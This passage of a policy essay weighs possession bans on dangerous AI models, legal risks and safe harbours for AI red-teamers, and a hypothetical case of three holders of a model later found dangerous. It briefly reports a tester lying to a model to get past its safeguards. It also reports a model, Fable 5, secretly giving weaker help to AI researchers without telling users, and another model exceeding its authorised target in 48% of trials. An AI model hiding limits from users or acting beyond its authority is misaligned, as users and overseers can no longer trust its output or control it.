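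The cost of testing also differs. Anyone can flick a knife for free, but Astra's best result with the Standard harness cost $26,098. A frontier developer can be expected to spend that much on testing, but a student can't be expected to do so before downloading a model. The developer also often has better tools than the officials who check its work, whereas Copeland lacked an officer's practice at flicking knives open. A large AI company therefore has much less excuse for not knowing what its models can do, although the METR results show that an honest company may still be unsure.

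### Enforcement against companies and against downloaders

New York's police could choose among huge numbers of people with drugs or folding knives, and few of those they arrested could afford a long legal fight. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they can pay for good lawyers. In March 2026 the US Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the government usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the company sued in two courts. One refused to suspend the label, but a judge in the other paused it with an injunction.

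Lawyers are less useful when a rule is so vague that officials can plausibly apply it to any company they like. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, but two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then offered it only to customers the government had approved, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research. This difference in treatment may be innocent, since officials do not need to order a company to do what it has agreed to do. But a company may also agree because it has just seen a competitor receive an order.

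Outsiders could more easily judge whether the government had treated the two companies fairly if they could see the test results. *Policy Pulse* reports that the government's testing centre had to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models that month, while its British counterpart continued to publish. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village, a group of AI security researchers, says it accepts that states may regulate AI companies but signed an open letter asking for a more transparent process.

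A threshold based on computing operations gives officials less discretion than a phrase such as "could lead to" superintelligence. A prosecutor would still decide what to charge, but she could not easily claim that a small model had crossed a limit of 10^26 operations.

If a ban also covered people who download models, many more people could be prosecuted. If 200,000 people had a prohibited model and prosecutors could bring 100 cases a year, they would charge one holder in 2,000 each year. They might well start with people they already disliked or suspected of something else, as happened when Steve Kurtz's bacteria led to a terrorism investigation. Most holders would have no more money for lawyers than the New Yorkers with folding knives.

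### Legal risks for independent testers

The criticism that possession offences can catch people doing lawful work applies almost unchanged to AI developers and researchers. Penetration testers need malicious software, plague researchers need samples of the bacterium, and people who test AI models for dangerous abilities need models that might have them.

Many independent testers question a company's system over the internet without possessing the model, so their legal risks come from other laws. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher might break the main US anti-hacking law just by testing a system in ways its terms of service forbid. The Supreme Court interpreted that law more narrowly in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under it. It is unclear how far this policy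 protects people who test AI for problems other than security flaws, such as harmful advice. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

Researchers sometimes lie to a model to test its safeguards, for example by claiming to be a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses whether fraud laws could hinder research that uses false information.

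Another American law prohibits people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems were trustworthy. A federal telecommunications agency supported an exemption, but the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than this law. The Copyright Office also found too little evidence that the law had deterred researchers, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains. The refusal still helped the researchers in one respect, because the Office confirmed that common testing techniques do not break the law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

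Supporters of new exemptions can try again in the round that began in 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* set 7 December as the deadline for the first comments and March 2027 for the last. But if Perlmutter was right, an exemption would not solve the main problem, which is that a company can close a tester's account.

### Safe harbours and company policies

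In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a voluntary safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue people who tested their systems in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that March calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also supported the idea. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of major developers in February 2025 and found that none yet protected outside testers comprehensively.

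On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. HackerOne's guidance adds that the company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. But the promise cannot stop a prosecutor, and it binds only companies that opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research applies to new programmes by default.

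Legislators could give testers firmer protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a safe harbour from both lawsuits and account suspensions, as Longpre and colleagues had proposed, but only for people who disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Companies could make much the same promises by contract while they wait for a law.

The leading developers have kept tighter control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work, which for some takes as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but wants to coordinate the timing. These arrangements may produce good research, but a company is unlikely to commission the test that would embarrass it most.

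Anthropic also angered researchers in June 2026. It had designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called this "appalling", and Fortune (2026) quoted several other critics. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible but did not remove it (Willison, 2026). Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and nonprofit researchers should have access without the restriction. Hidden limits are a particular problem for testers, who may conclude that a model is less capable than it is.

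Outsiders can find it hard to tell why an account was closed. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j said that OpenAI had closed his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he wrote about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, he denied using OpenAI's service to find or exploit flaws, and by 28 October the company had not confirmed why it closed the account. One man's report is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the Copyright Office was right to want better evidence that the law deters people.

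Researchers who download open-weight models can run any tests they like and publish the results without a company's permission, but a possession ban without an exemption would end this. Research on anthrax and Ebola after 2002 suggests that a field can survive strict possession rules, but those scientists could register and usually worked for institutions that could handle the paperwork.

### One model and three holders

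Suppose a company with revenue of $5 billion trains an open-weight model and publishes it after finding nothing dangerous in its tests. A university group downloads a copy to study how the model stores knowledge of chemistry. A volunteer adds a copy to his website, which offers hundreds of models for public download, but never runs it. Nine months later, an evaluator with better tools shows that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, an ability that puts it over the legal threshold. The company and the university group learn of this immediately, but the volunteer learns of it a month later.

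The table compares four possible rules. The rule in the third row excuses testing and research through a purpose defence but does not require prosecutors to prove knowledge.

| Rule | Company | University group | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability ban | Guilty since it trained the model | Guilty since the download | Guilty since he stored the copy |
| Knowledge-based ban | Guilty if it keeps the model after the discovery | Guilty if it keeps its copy, even for research | Not guilty until he hears and has time to delete it |
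| Ban with a purpose defence | Excused for copies it uses only for testing | Excused if it can show its purpose | Guilty, because he is not doing research |
| Duty on large developers only | Must report the danger and secure the copies it controls | No duty | No duty |

The strict-liability ban makes all three guilty for nine months when none of them had reason to think anything was wrong. Its only advantage over the knowledge-based ban is that nobody can escape by pretending not to know. That matters most for the company, which might have seen a worrying result in its own tests and kept quiet. But prosecutors could look for evidence of such a result in the company's records.

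A possession ban would need both the knowledge requirement and the purpose defence. The knowledge requirement protects only the volunteer, because the university group knows what it has. The purpose defence protects only the group, which has it for study.

Even then, the university group might have trouble proving its purpose. In 2026 Anthropic cut off several biologists because their work looked close to bioweapons research, although it could not determine whether they meant any harm. One of them wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A grant proposal is normally good evidence of honest research, but here it contributed to the suspicion. The researchers had also hidden their location and the purpose of their work, as a spy would, but so might an ordinary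 scientist in a country where Claude is not available. A company can close an account despite such doubts, even though a jury with the same doubts should acquit if the prosecution bears the burden of proof.

A duty on large developers avoids nearly all of these problems, but it leaves the model on the volunteer's website. His position can be compared to a service provider's under copyright law. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is not liable for its users' copyright infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). The volunteer has no such intention. But a recipe for nerve agent is much more dangerous than a pirated song, so it seems reasonable to expect him to remove the model once someone tells him what it can do. Britain's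 law on AI image generators treats websites that store users' files roughly this way.

Officials could make this easier by publishing the model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. The volunteer could then search his whole collection in minutes without testing anything. Slightly altering the model would change its fingerprint, so prosecutors would need other evidence against people who tried to evade the ban. But innocent holders are the people who need clear notice, and most of them would have unaltered copies.

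### The case for banning too much

Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people, or everyone, can accept most of these criticisms and still want a broad ban. She can argue that if a model scores 17.5% on a test with one set of tools and 98% with another, a reassuring result does not prove that the model is safe. A government that waits for proof of a lethal ability may get that proof only after thousands of people have copies of the model. On this view, the government should set the threshold well below the level of ability it fears, even though this means banning many harmless models.

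Banning a harmless model is also a much smaller mistake than allowing a dangerous one. A government can lift a ban, as Commerce did after 18 days in June, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread. If the danger is human extinction, the comparison with 990 harmless owners of a stolen or misused device is misleading, because the harmless owners would die too.

She can also reject the comparison with a gun in a locked cabinet, because AI agents can cause harm that no person has chosen. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their instructions when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI research fellows, warned in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that companies often use models internally without safeguards. Simester and von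 Hirsch's objection to punishing people for later choices has much less force if no human makes the later choice.

This is a good argument for controlling what developers do before release. It is less persuasive for the university's copy or the volunteer's, since a stored model does nothing until someone runs it. It also does not show that capability is the right thing to measure. In the same OpenAI test, the more capable GPT-6 Astra exceeded its target in 0% of cases. OpenAI designed the test and was advertising the model, so the result is not strong evidence that Astra is safe, but it suggests that a more capable model need not be more disobedient.

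Her argument about notice is the hardest to answer. Telling innocent holders that a model can help make nerve agents also tells would-be murderers which file to download. A strict ban that applied from the start would need no announcement, and might discourage people from downloading powerful models at all. She may think these advantages are worth losing some research.

Officials could reduce the danger by privately asking the main hosting sites to remove the model before they published its fingerprint. Some copies would still reach people who would misuse them. But keeping the fingerprint secret would leave the volunteer offering the model to strangers for longer, and the threat of prison cannot make him delete a file he has no reason to think is dangerous. If extinction is a real possibility, the government has a strong reason to get his copy deleted, by force if he refuses, but much less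 reason to convict him for possessing it during the month before he knew it was dangerous.
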